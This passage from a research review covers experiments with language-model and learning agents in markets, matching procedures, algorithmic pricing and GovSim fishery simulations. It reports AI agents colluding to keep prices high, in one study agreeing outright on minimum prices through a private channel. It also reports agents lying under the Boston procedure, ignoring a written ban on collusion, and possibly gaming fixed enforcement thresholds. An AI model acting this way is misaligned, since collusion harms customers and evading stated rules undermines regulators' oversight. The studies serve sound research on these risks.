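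In the posted markets, the side that set the prices did badly. A seller who asks too much may find no customer, and the agents asked for so little that buyers took most of the gain. (Sellers would do better if they all asked for more, which is why pricing agents raise concerns about collusion.) Most of the lost surplus came from trades that never happened. If the asks are 40, 50 and 66 and three buyers all choose the seller at 40, two of them don't get to trade. Such collisions are probably one reason these markets averaged only about one and a half trades.

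The double auction produced almost as many trades as the call market but much less surplus. Since the two best trades are worth 96 per cent of the total, some units must have gone to buyers with lower values or come from sellers with higher costs. Each time the buyer who values a unit at 50 gets one in place of the buyer who values it at 70, the group loses 20. Agents also bid further below their values and asked further above their costs than in the call market.

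Bilateral bargaining loses some surplus because traders are paired at random. Thirteen of the 16 possible pairs can gain by trading, but buyers who value the good highly are often matched with high-cost sellers. Averaged over all pairings, perfect bargainers would realise a surplus of 101 out of the 120 available, or 84 per cent. The agents lost a further 28 percentage points by failing to agree, as the parties do in the Myerson–Satterthwaite example. Although this was the worst of the five markets, its completed trades were priced closest to the competitive range, so a researcher who looked only at prices would have ranked it first.

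### No model is best everywhere

The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the percentage of surplus that each realised.

| Procedure | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
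| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in the call market and last in the double auction. In bilateral bargaining it realised 81 per cent, close to the 84 per cent that random pairing allows, so its agents rarely failed to agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst in bargaining and best in the double auction, where its agents did better than in the call market.

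The procedures require different skills. In the call market, an agent only has to state a reasonable price, and the program matches buyers with sellers. In this double auction, it also has to decide whether to accept an offer or post its own, and it gets only one turn. An agent that arrives early has few offers to accept, and if it posts a greedy price, it cannot come back to improve it. That may be where Gemini failed, but Chupilkin's published figures on offers pool all four models, so they cannot confirm this.

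The ranking of procedures also depends on the one set of values and costs that Chupilkin tested. Because the third trade is worth so little, a procedure that loses it still scores well. If all three trades were worth 40, losing one would forfeit a third of the surplus. The agents also had little time to learn in five periods, and nobody had trained them to trade. Training them on profit could change their behaviour considerably, as it did for the models that Piche and colleagues taught to defect. Chupilkin therefore treats the percentages as evidence that procedures matter, not as stable estimates for language models or people.

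### Traders that bid at random

How much of the call market's success is due to the agents, and how much to the procedure? In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder approached this question by comparing people trading in a double auction with unskilled programs that named random prices. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes the two kinds of program. One named any price, even one that would lose money. The other also chose at random, but never bid above its value as a buyer or asked less than its cost as a seller.

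Neither kind learned or tried to make a profit. Yet *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) reports that markets of the constrained programs realised about as much surplus as markets of people, although they spread the profits among traders less well. Gode and Sunder concluded that "learning, intelligence, or profit motivation is not necessary" for an efficient double auction.

Under this constraint, random bids can still sort Chupilkin's traders by how much they value a unit. The buyer who values it at 100 bids anywhere from 0 to 100, and the buyer who values it at 50 bids only up to 50, so the first outbids the second three times out of four. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, add that mistakes tend to be rarer when they lose more value. A buyer who values a unit at 64 would often displace the buyer who values it at 70, but the group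 would lose only 6. The buyer at 50 would displace the buyer at 70 less often, and the group would then lose 20.

Critics have disputed both what the constraint represents and what it achieves. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that refusing to trade at a loss is rational behaviour, not a market rule, and that the programs without it did not trade efficiently. A real market cannot stop a buyer from bidding above its value, because nobody else knows that value. This objection also applies to Chupilkin's experiment, where the program lowered any bid above the buyer's value and raised any ask below the seller's cost. It could do this only because the experimenter had assigned the values and costs.

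Gjerstad and Shachat also show that the random traders' prices never settled. The typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets of people and 1.74 for programs that learned from past offers. *Zero is Not Enough* shows that even the average price can differ from the competitive level when supply and demand are not mirror images, and proposes using traders that learn in a simple way instead.

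Gode and Sunder's program cancelled all outstanding offers after every trade, so traders who had not yet traded could name new prices. They called this a simplification, and the most useful criticism for designers concerns its effect. *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2008) compared markets of 200 constrained random traders with and without this feature. The traders realised 91 per cent of the surplus on average with it, and 49.7 per cent when each could act only once. Rules can therefore replace a great deal of intelligence, but only if they give unlucky traders another chance to trade.

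Chupilkin's double auction also gives each trader only one turn, which makes it harder than the markets behind the double auction's reputation. His agents' 71.5 per cent is better than 49.7 per cent, but the two markets differ in size and in the traders' values, so the gap does not show how much the language models contributed. Running random traders through all five of Chupilkin's procedures would measure their contribution.

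### More turns, one cent at a time

Extra turns help random traders because each new price may be very different from the last, but language-model agents use them differently. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) recreated a double auction that the economist Vernon Smith had tested on people and described in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had up to 300 turns in each of five rounds. The competitive outcome was six trades at $2.00.

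| Traders | Surplus realised, range over five rounds | Price dispersion in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79–91% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% | 15.6% |
| Smith's human traders | Not reported | 3.5% |

Dispersion here means how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. It fell steadily among Smith's traders, from 11.8 per cent in the first round, so five rounds were enough for people to learn. Among the models, only GPT-5.4 mini showed a similar decline.

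Most agents improved on the best offer by a single cent, which kept their possible profit high but barely narrowed the gap between buyers and sellers. Closing a one-dollar gap this way takes 100 turns, a third of the round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents accepted an offer when the gap was about 50 cents, while GPT-5.4's mostly waited until it had almost vanished, and many rounds ended before then. A longer round might have produced more trades, but the instructions told agents only to maximise profit and did not mention the risk of not trading.

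The desire for profit, which Gode and Sunder had found unnecessary, was harmful here because the agents gave too little weight to the chance of earning nothing. The study also shows that prices can stay above the competitive level simply because the agents trade badly, which makes collusion harder to identify.

### When truth is the best choice

Agents in these markets gain by exaggerating, and trades fail when they exaggerate too much. An incentive-compatible rule should remove the problem if the agents recognise that honesty is their best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this in markets without prices, where five applicants seek places with five employers, high schools or nurseries. The applicants ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and knew everyone's preferences.

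The best-known procedure is deferred acceptance. Each applicant submits a ranking and applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it prefers and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. A school can later drop the applicant it holds for one it prefers. Suppose Clara wants school X most and school Y second. X rejects her in favor of Emil, so she applies to Y. Y is holding David but prefers Clara, so it drops him and keeps her. Honestly ranking X first did not hurt her chance at Y.

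Under the Boston procedure, which Boston once used for its schools, every acceptance is final. Y would have accepted David in the first round, and Clara would have lost both places. She would have done better by claiming that Y was her first choice.

The agents responded to this difference. Three of the five sets of preferences came from an earlier experiment with people. In two of those three, the agents reported truthfully 95 per cent of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 per cent of people. Under the Boston procedure the agents often lied, and those who did generally got a better place, sometimes leaving another applicant with a worse one. When applicants took turns choosing in random order, they were truthful 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

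Honesty also helped keep the matchings stable. A matching is stable if no applicant and school would both prefer each other to their current partners. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 per cent of trials in every setting. When the program instead paired agents at random to negotiate freely, the rate reached only 60 per cent in the best setting. Negotiation worked better when applicants could choose whom to approach, and in a few settings it almost always produced a stable matching, but its success depended heavily on the agents' preferences.

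Agents did not always tell the truth, even when it was provably their best choice. In top trading cycles, applicants in effect swap the priorities they hold at different schools, and lying never helps, but Gemini's applicants were truthful only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Honest reports would always have produced a matching in which no applicant could do better without another doing worse. In some job-market trials, the agents reached such a matching less than half the time. The complexity of the procedure may have confused them. The agents also named procedures and their best strategies without prompting, so some of their honesty may come from textbooks and might not carry over to a new rule with the same incentives.

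Designers can make the incentives easier to recognise. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models, including GPT-4o, in second-price auctions and deferred acceptance. In the auctions, the models tended to bid below their values. Their most common plan was to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. When the price instead rose step by step and the models only had to decide whether to stay in, their bids moved closer to their values.

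Adding a short explanation, without changing the procedure, brought agents closer to truthful play. In deferred acceptance, telling agents that a rejection only sends them to their next choice cut the share of school pairs they ranked in the wrong order from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. A similar explanation in the auction reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, although none of the 600 plans the agents wrote repeated the reason it gave. Asking them to think about their rivals' bids made the errors larger. More capable models already played almost truthfully, so such explanations could improve little.

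## Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high

Sellers in Chupilkin's posted-offer markets left most of the gain to the buyers, but those markets lasted only five periods. Sellers who meet thousands of times may learn to keep their prices high together. Competition authorities worry that firms' pricing programs could learn to do this without being told to collude.

### Two sellers and 15 prices

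Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs 1 to make, and in every period each seller chooses one of 15 prices at the same time as the other. Most customers prefer the cheaper seller, some stay with the more expensive one and some buy nothing. If each seller makes its best reply to the other's price in a single period, both charge about 1.47, the competitive benchmark. The monopoly benchmark, the price that maximises their joint profit, is about 1.93.

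| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Undercutting raises a seller's profit for one period, just as defecting raises a player's payoff for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. By the retaliation calculation in the background section, sellers can sustain the monopoly price if they weight the next period's profit at least 0.4 times as much as this period's. The simulated sellers used a weight of 0.95.

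Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of prices in the last period and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

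new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

At first the program picks all its prices at random. Random choices become rarer with time, falling to about 2 per cent after a million periods. The rest of the time, the program charges the price with the highest estimate. It doesn't know how customers respond to prices, and it can't send messages to its rival.

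Calvano and colleagues measured the result with an index:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An average profit of 0.3203, for example, gives a gain of (0.3203 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.85, or 85 per cent. This was the average gain over 1,000 runs of the main experiment, and other learning settings gave between 70 and 90 per cent. The gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. It was only 16 per cent when sellers gave the next period a weight of 0.35, and also small when they could not remember past prices. Prices were therefore high mainly when sellers could retaliate and gave future profits enough weight for retaliation to deter them.

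### A forced price cut

The programs might also have set high prices because they had failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. To look for punishment, they let the programs settle, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period.

The other seller cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, it dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases the forced cut was unprofitable, and it typically reduced the future profits of the seller that made it by 3 to 4 per cent. After a small forced cut, both sellers charged less than the forced price before returning to the old one. Calvano and colleagues regard this as further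 evidence of punishment, since a drift back to the old price would not involve lower prices first.

### Training time, rival programs and settings

With moderate exploration, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. At one price change an hour, that would take 97 years. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) add that sellers who discount the future this heavily would hardly care about the result, because earnings after period 165 make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total they are trying to maximise.

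In those first 165 periods, the programs choose nearly every price at random. They still earn 0.28 a period, a profit gain of 50 per cent without any learning, because most of the 15 prices lie above the competitive level. When den Boer and colleagues centred the price range on the competitive price, random pricing earned over 20 per cent less than competitive pricing would.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train a program before they use it. But such training has limited value. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time, which was still tens of thousands of periods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) gives a stronger answer. It tested more advanced algorithms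 in the same kind of market, and in some runs they learned collusive prices much faster, with each seller's strategy a best reply to the other's.

Another dispute concerns what a program learns from each period. A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it charged. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied synchronous learning, in which a program also works out what every other price would have earned and updates all its estimates at once. With this method, prices fell to the competitive level. The programs counted only current profit and so had no incentive to collude, which means the high prices they reached without synchronous learning must have come from a failure to learn.

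Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs learn genuine collusion when they explore at random, and that the programs with spurious high prices had explored mechanically. Their reply defends the original result but does not extend it to firms that know enough about demand to use synchronous learning.

Den Boer and colleagues also asked whether a firm would want to use Q-learning. They paired it with Exp3, an established algorithm that favours prices that have earned well and ignores the rival's past prices. The table shows one seller's profit gain when both sellers give future profits a lot of weight.

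| Seller's program | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 49% | 26% |
| Exp3 | 62% | 37% |

Exp3 earns more against either rival, yet two sellers with Exp3 earn less than two with Q-learning. The choice of program is thus a prisoner's dilemma too, and selfish firms should abandon the program that keeps prices higher. (All four figures are positive partly because of the price range.)

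The results also depend on technical settings. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), enough random exploration removes the collusion, and there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely. The number of available prices also matters. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained pairs of sellers for two million periods each. The average price ended 64 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level when sellers had 15 prices to choose from, but only 24 per cent of the way when they had 100.

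Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 70 per cent when the programs could choose among 100 prices. Part of the gap comes from comparing prices with profits, because a price a quarter of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level already brings more than a third of the extra profit. The rest is probably because Calvano and colleagues trained their programs until their behaviour settled.

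### A price rise draws the same response

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also repeated the forced price cut, with 1,024 pairs of sellers and learning switched off, and confirmed the original pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent.

Then they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival responded in the same way, cutting its price from about 1.78 to 1.51 in 960 pairs before prices recovered. Human cartels are not known to punish a member for charging more. In nine pairs out of ten, the two sellers' tables led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Prices also returned 70 per cent of the time in pairs that had learned nothing and had random numbers in their tables.

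The most damaging test was a search for each seller's best possible plan against its rival's fixed strategy. On average, this plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the seller's own strategy. So the rival's response makes a single price cut unprofitable, but a well-planned series of cuts is still profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither program tries the better plan once random exploration has faded.

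Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their runs, each seller was responding optimally to the other at the prices they had reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that check as testing one price change at a time, which would make the two findings compatible. Training length also explains some of the difference. In five pairs that they trained until the programs settled, the best plan gained 10.4 per cent.

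Customers pay the high price under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is correct. A seller that expects punishment may keep its prices high with any partner that seems able to retaliate, while a seller whose habits fit only one partner stops sustaining high prices when that partner changes, at least until it learns again.

### Language models get there in 300 periods

Language models need no separate training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two sellers running on GPT-4, a model from 2023, in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. In each period, the prompt gave each agent its cost, the last 100 periods of prices and its own results, and the plans and insights it had written for itself. The prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion, describe demand or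 reveal that the competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The profit wording repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The sales wording pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. By the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level with both wordings. With the profit wording, they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the two sellers' total profit came close to the monopoly maximum.

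When asked, agents with the profit wording also said that a lower price sells more. The sales wording therefore seems to have shifted the agents' attention rather than given them new information. A shopkeeper could write either version without intending to collude, and ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether the wording would lead a merchant to collude.

Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans to find out why prices stayed high. Only 239 sentences mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were about avoiding one, and 60 per cent of those 221 came from agents with the profit wording.

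A model's writing may have little effect on its actions, so the researchers tested the connection. They returned to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a monopoly markup of 0.925. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Both tests also erased the agent's insights, but that alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Fear of price wars therefore raises prices, although one such sentence accounts for only a small part of the markup.

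Evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. When a rival's price was 1 unit lower, an agent's price in the next period tended to be about 0.10 lower with the profit wording and 0.02 lower with the sales wording. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but agents that merely followed the market a little would produce the same pattern.

The main results held when the researchers added random noise, made the sellers unequal or gave them different algorithms. According to the August 2026 version of the study, they also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The speed objection to Calvano and colleagues' experiment therefore does not apply to language models. However, 300 periods in one simple market are not enough to show how long such prices would last.

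Sellers that can talk to each other may also agree on prices outright. In a pricing experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents given a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the agents had no direct channel, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because fierce competition between identical sellers would also bring their prices together, close to the wholesale price.

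### High prices without a threat

The computer scientists Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and two colleagues have shown that prices might stay high even if a regulator required sellers to use programs that cannot threaten. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* explains their argument, which starts from a learning program called a no-swap-regret algorithm. In the long run, a seller with such a program could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with some other price. Jason Hartline and two students showed in 2024 that prices are competitive when all sellers use these programs and reach equilibrium.

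Suppose one seller, Ben, uses such a program, while the other, Ada, ignores his prices and sets hers at random, charging 10 coins 60 per cent of the time and 5 coins otherwise. The goods cost nothing to make, and customers will pay up to 10 coins and always choose the cheaper seller. If Ben charges just under 10 coins, he makes the sale 60 per cent of the time and earns about 6 coins on average. If he charges just under 5, he always makes the sale but earns only about 5. His program therefore learns to charge just under 10, and customers pay about 8 coins above cost on average.

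Ada earns 2 coins on average from the periods in which she charges 5. She could win every customer by always undercutting Ben, but his program would learn to lower its prices too. Collina and Arunachaleswaran found a strategy that spreads Ada's lower prices over a wide range, which makes the two sellers' profits nearly equal. Neither can then gain by switching to another program, so the high prices are an equilibrium, even though Ada ignores her rival and Ben only responds sensibly to the prices he sees.

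This makes a ban hard to write. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that collusion requires an agreement in the United States, so high prices set by programs that never communicate are generally lawful. A wider ban could cover retaliation, but it would miss Ada and Ben. It could instead cover all prices above the competitive level, which *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) distinguishes from collusion. Regulators would then need to know the competitive price, which researchers can calculate only because they invented the market. That ban would also apply to sellers that trade badly, as Struski and colleagues' agents did.

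Hartline would instead allow only no-swap-regret programs, and he and his students have devised a way to check whether a program qualifies without reading its code. The rule is precise and would forbid Ada's strategy, but it would also forbid many simple pricing habits. Roth points out that being "kind of dumb" has never been illegal. Hartline doesn't regard Ada's case as collusion, because he thinks collusion requires two parties. He also accepts that his rule would not prevent every bad outcome when a permitted program competes with a person.

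### A written ban and an enforced one

Even a clearly worded ban may have little effect on agents that pursue profit. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a market with no rule, one with a written prohibition and one with an enforced rule. They concluded that prohibitions that only state what is forbidden "do not bind under optimisation pressure".

The market has two firms and two goods. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price of each good falls as total output rises, which economists call Cournot competition. Each firm makes one of the goods more cheaply than its rival, so the firms can collude by dividing the market, each producing only that good.

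The experiment is modelled on one by Lin and colleagues from 2024. In that experiment, a unit costs 40 or 50 to make, and its price is 100 minus half the total output. If the firms compete, both make both goods, the price is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market so that each makes one good, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm that then entered its rival's market could gain another 200 a round until the rival responded.

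With no rule, the agents' prompt described only the market and the goal of profit. With the written prohibition, the prompt also included a ban on collusion and market division. With the enforced rule, a program checked output and market shares for signs that firms were dividing the market. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Firms could regain good standing by competing again, and each round they received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

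As with the fine in the coin game, the expected penalty has to at least equal the gain from breaking the rule. With an extra profit of 356 and an even chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 712. A fine of 35 per cent on a profit of 1,800 is only 630, so the threat of higher fines matters.

The researchers ran 90 markets under each regime, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive level.

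| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rule reduced the collusion score in all six combinations of models. The written ban, an instruction in the prompt, had mixed effects. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it, scoring 2.40 instead of 3.20, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more, scoring 3.60 instead of 2.93.

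The enforcement program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so most firms changed course only after it acted against them, if they changed at all. The fines also account for some of the lost profit, so the profit figures don't measure how much customers saved.

A more serious weakness is that the enforcement program monitored specialisation and concentration, which also make up the collusion score. Agents may have learned to avoid those signs without competing much harder, and the researchers acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds. The comparison also leaves out a regime with notices but no fines, so some of the benefit may come from the regular feedback rather than the fines.

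### Steering customers to the cheaper seller

A marketplace can also change the reward for cutting prices without deciding whether anyone has colluded. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) uses economic theory and simulated Q-learning sellers to study platform rules that reward sellers for lower prices.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, such a rule could increase the gain from undercutting. When both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.93, each earns 0.34, and the best price cut raises the cutter's profit by about a fifth, to 0.41. Suppose the platform shows customers only the cheaper seller and picks one at random if prices are equal. At 1.93, each seller then earns 0.27 on average, but a seller that undercuts by a tiny amount doubles its profit to 0.53.

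But steering also makes a price war more damaging, because it drives competitive prices down to cost and profits to zero. The weight sellers must place on the next period to sustain high prices therefore rises only from about 0.4 to about 0.5, still far below the 0.95 of the simulated sellers. When Calvano and colleagues made the products identical, so that all customers chose the cheaper seller, the profit gain still exceeded 77 per cent. A platform could go further by continuing to favour the seller that cut its price first, even after the rival matches the cut. The rival could then not win its customers back by retaliating. Customers, however, may not see a product they would have preferred at a slightly higher price.

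Whether a platform wants lower prices depends partly on how it earns money. In Calvano and colleagues' market, customers buy 29 per cent more units at the competitive price than at the monopoly price. At the competitive price, a platform that charges a fixed fee per sale would therefore earn more, while one that takes a percentage of sales revenue would earn about 1 per cent less.

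## Language-model villagers sharing a fishery: GovSim

People who share a fishery need the same restraint as sellers who keep prices high, but everybody gains from it in a fishery, while sellers' restraint comes at their customers' expense. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which tests whether language-model agents can manage a shared resource by talking to one another, without a planner or enforceable rules.

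### A lake that doubles every month

Five villagers fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month follows the same steps:

1. Each villager privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the villagers ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish one ton at a time at random.
2. The villagers meet. A mayor announces what each of them caught, and they discuss it freely.
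3. Each villager notes what to remember from the conversation, draws general lessons from its memories and plans ahead.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again.

A run lasts at most 12 months, but the prompt leaves out this limit. In the prompt, a ton of fish earns 1,000 dollars and each villager wants to maximise their own income in the long run. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass and each flock eats one hectare. In the other, factory owners share a river and each pallet of goods pollutes 1 per cent of the water.

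If the lake holds h tons and the villagers catch x tons in total, it will hold 2(h − x) tons next month, so the stock doesn't shrink as long as they catch no more than half of it. If the lake starts full, they can catch 50 tons every month, or 10 each, and each villager ends the year with 120 tons. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each.

A selfish villager has little reason to empty the lake if the others hold back. While the other four catch 10 tons each, it could take the remaining 60 in the first month, but it would catch twice as much by taking 10 tons a month for a year. It has more reason to take slightly too much. Suppose one villager catches 15 tons in a month and the others 10 each. The lake recovers only to 90 tons, and all five must cut their catch to 8 tons each for a month to refill it. Over the year, the offender gets 123 tons and the others 118 each.

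Fear that the others will overfish is a stronger reason to overfish. If the other four each ask for 25 tons or more, the fish stock will collapse whatever the fifth villager does, so that villager should ask for as much as it can get.

### Forty-three collapses out of 45

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024 in all three scenarios. They ran each model five times per scenario, with the same model playing all five villagers. Only 2 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario sustained the resource in every run, and both were in the fishery. In the other 43, the resource collapsed at least once, and in 36 of those it collapsed in all five runs. The table shows how many runs lasted the full year.

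| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Each of the other 11 models | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The fishery may be easier because villagers have to think about only one quantity, whereas shepherds have to relate sheep to grass.

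Besides survival, Piatti and colleagues recorded the average catch per villager, efficiency (the catch as a share of the possible 120 tons), equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient) and over-usage (the share of individual catches that exceeded the sustainable amount). GPT-4o's villagers never let the fishery collapse, but they fished too cautiously and caught only 71 tons each, an efficiency of 59 per cent. GPT-4-turbo's villagers caught 109 tons each.

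In 30 of the 45 combinations, the agents used up the entire resource in the first month of every run. The first discussion comes after the first harvest, so they could not agree on a limit before the resource was gone.

### Discussion, a greedy newcomer and a hint

When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion, overuse by the four models in the table rose by 22 per cent. They had GPT-4-turbo sort the villagers' remarks by purpose. It classed 54 per cent as negotiation, 45 per cent as information, and only 1 per cent as excuses or punishment, which shared a category. The villagers usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch, but they could enforce it only through more talk.

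To see whether such an agreement could survive a selfish outsider, the researchers let four villagers fish together for three months and then added a newcomer. They prompted it to want only to make money and not to care if the fish disappeared. In the fishery, the newcomer took a large first catch but reduced its catches after talking to the others. All five runs lasted the year, but equality fell from 98 to 86 per cent and the average catch from 109 to 81 tons. In the pasture, every run with a newcomer ended in the fourth or fifth month, though few runs there lasted the year even without one.

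The largest gains came from adding one sentence, a hint that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink next month. The hint is based on what moral philosophers call universalization, judging an act by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. On average, groups with the hint survived four months longer and caught 29 tons more per villager. Claude 3 Haiku's fishery had collapsed in the first month of every run, but with the hint it survived every run and yielded 109 tons.

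However, the hint also contained the answer. It stated 10 tons when the lake was full, so a model could succeed by copying that number without considering what everybody else would do. *Kant-Q* (2026) comes closer to testing the principle alone. It trains reinforcement learning agents in a simplified version of the fishery, using a rule based on what each agent would earn if all acted alike. The agents learned to catch exactly 10 tons each and reached the full 120.

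### Reruns with newer models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and found that the same models passed and failed as in the original study. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, an open model released after that study, and its villagers caught 119.4 of the possible 120 tons. The original result therefore partly reflects what models could do in early 2024.

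Newer models still sometimes fail. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each villager needs 7 units of fish a month and drops out if its catch and savings cannot cover them. A full lake can supply 50 units a month, more than the 35 that five villagers need. The lake collapsed in 11 of 40 runs, and only 21 runs lasted the year without anyone starving. The need for food makes these figures hard to compare with the 2024 results, and several of the models were small. Preliminary runs of *MASTOC-LLM*, which simulates three herders on shared grassland, also produced recurring patterns of collapse with small recent models.

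Rehm then let the villagers write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The number of runs without starvation rose from 21 to 30, but after a correction for multiple tests the difference could be due to chance. When the lake's capacity fell too low to feed all five, laws made no significant difference. Villagers proposed many laws to expel a member but seldom passed them. When they were given a well-stocked treasury, all five survived in ten runs because they could vote to share it out.

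### Joining a group that can punish

GovSim's villagers could only complain about a neighbour who overfished. The public goods experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, discussed in the background section, let agents punish one another. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between two groups, each with its own common pot. Only one group let members reward or punish one another after seeing the contributions. Agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

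A token spent on a reward gives another member one token, and a token spent on punishment takes three away. If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 20 × (1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens. The other six can remove that gain by spending one token each on punishment, which takes away 18. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperates fully, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

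The table shows averages over all rounds. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Chose the sanctioning group | Contribution (of 20) | Free-riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
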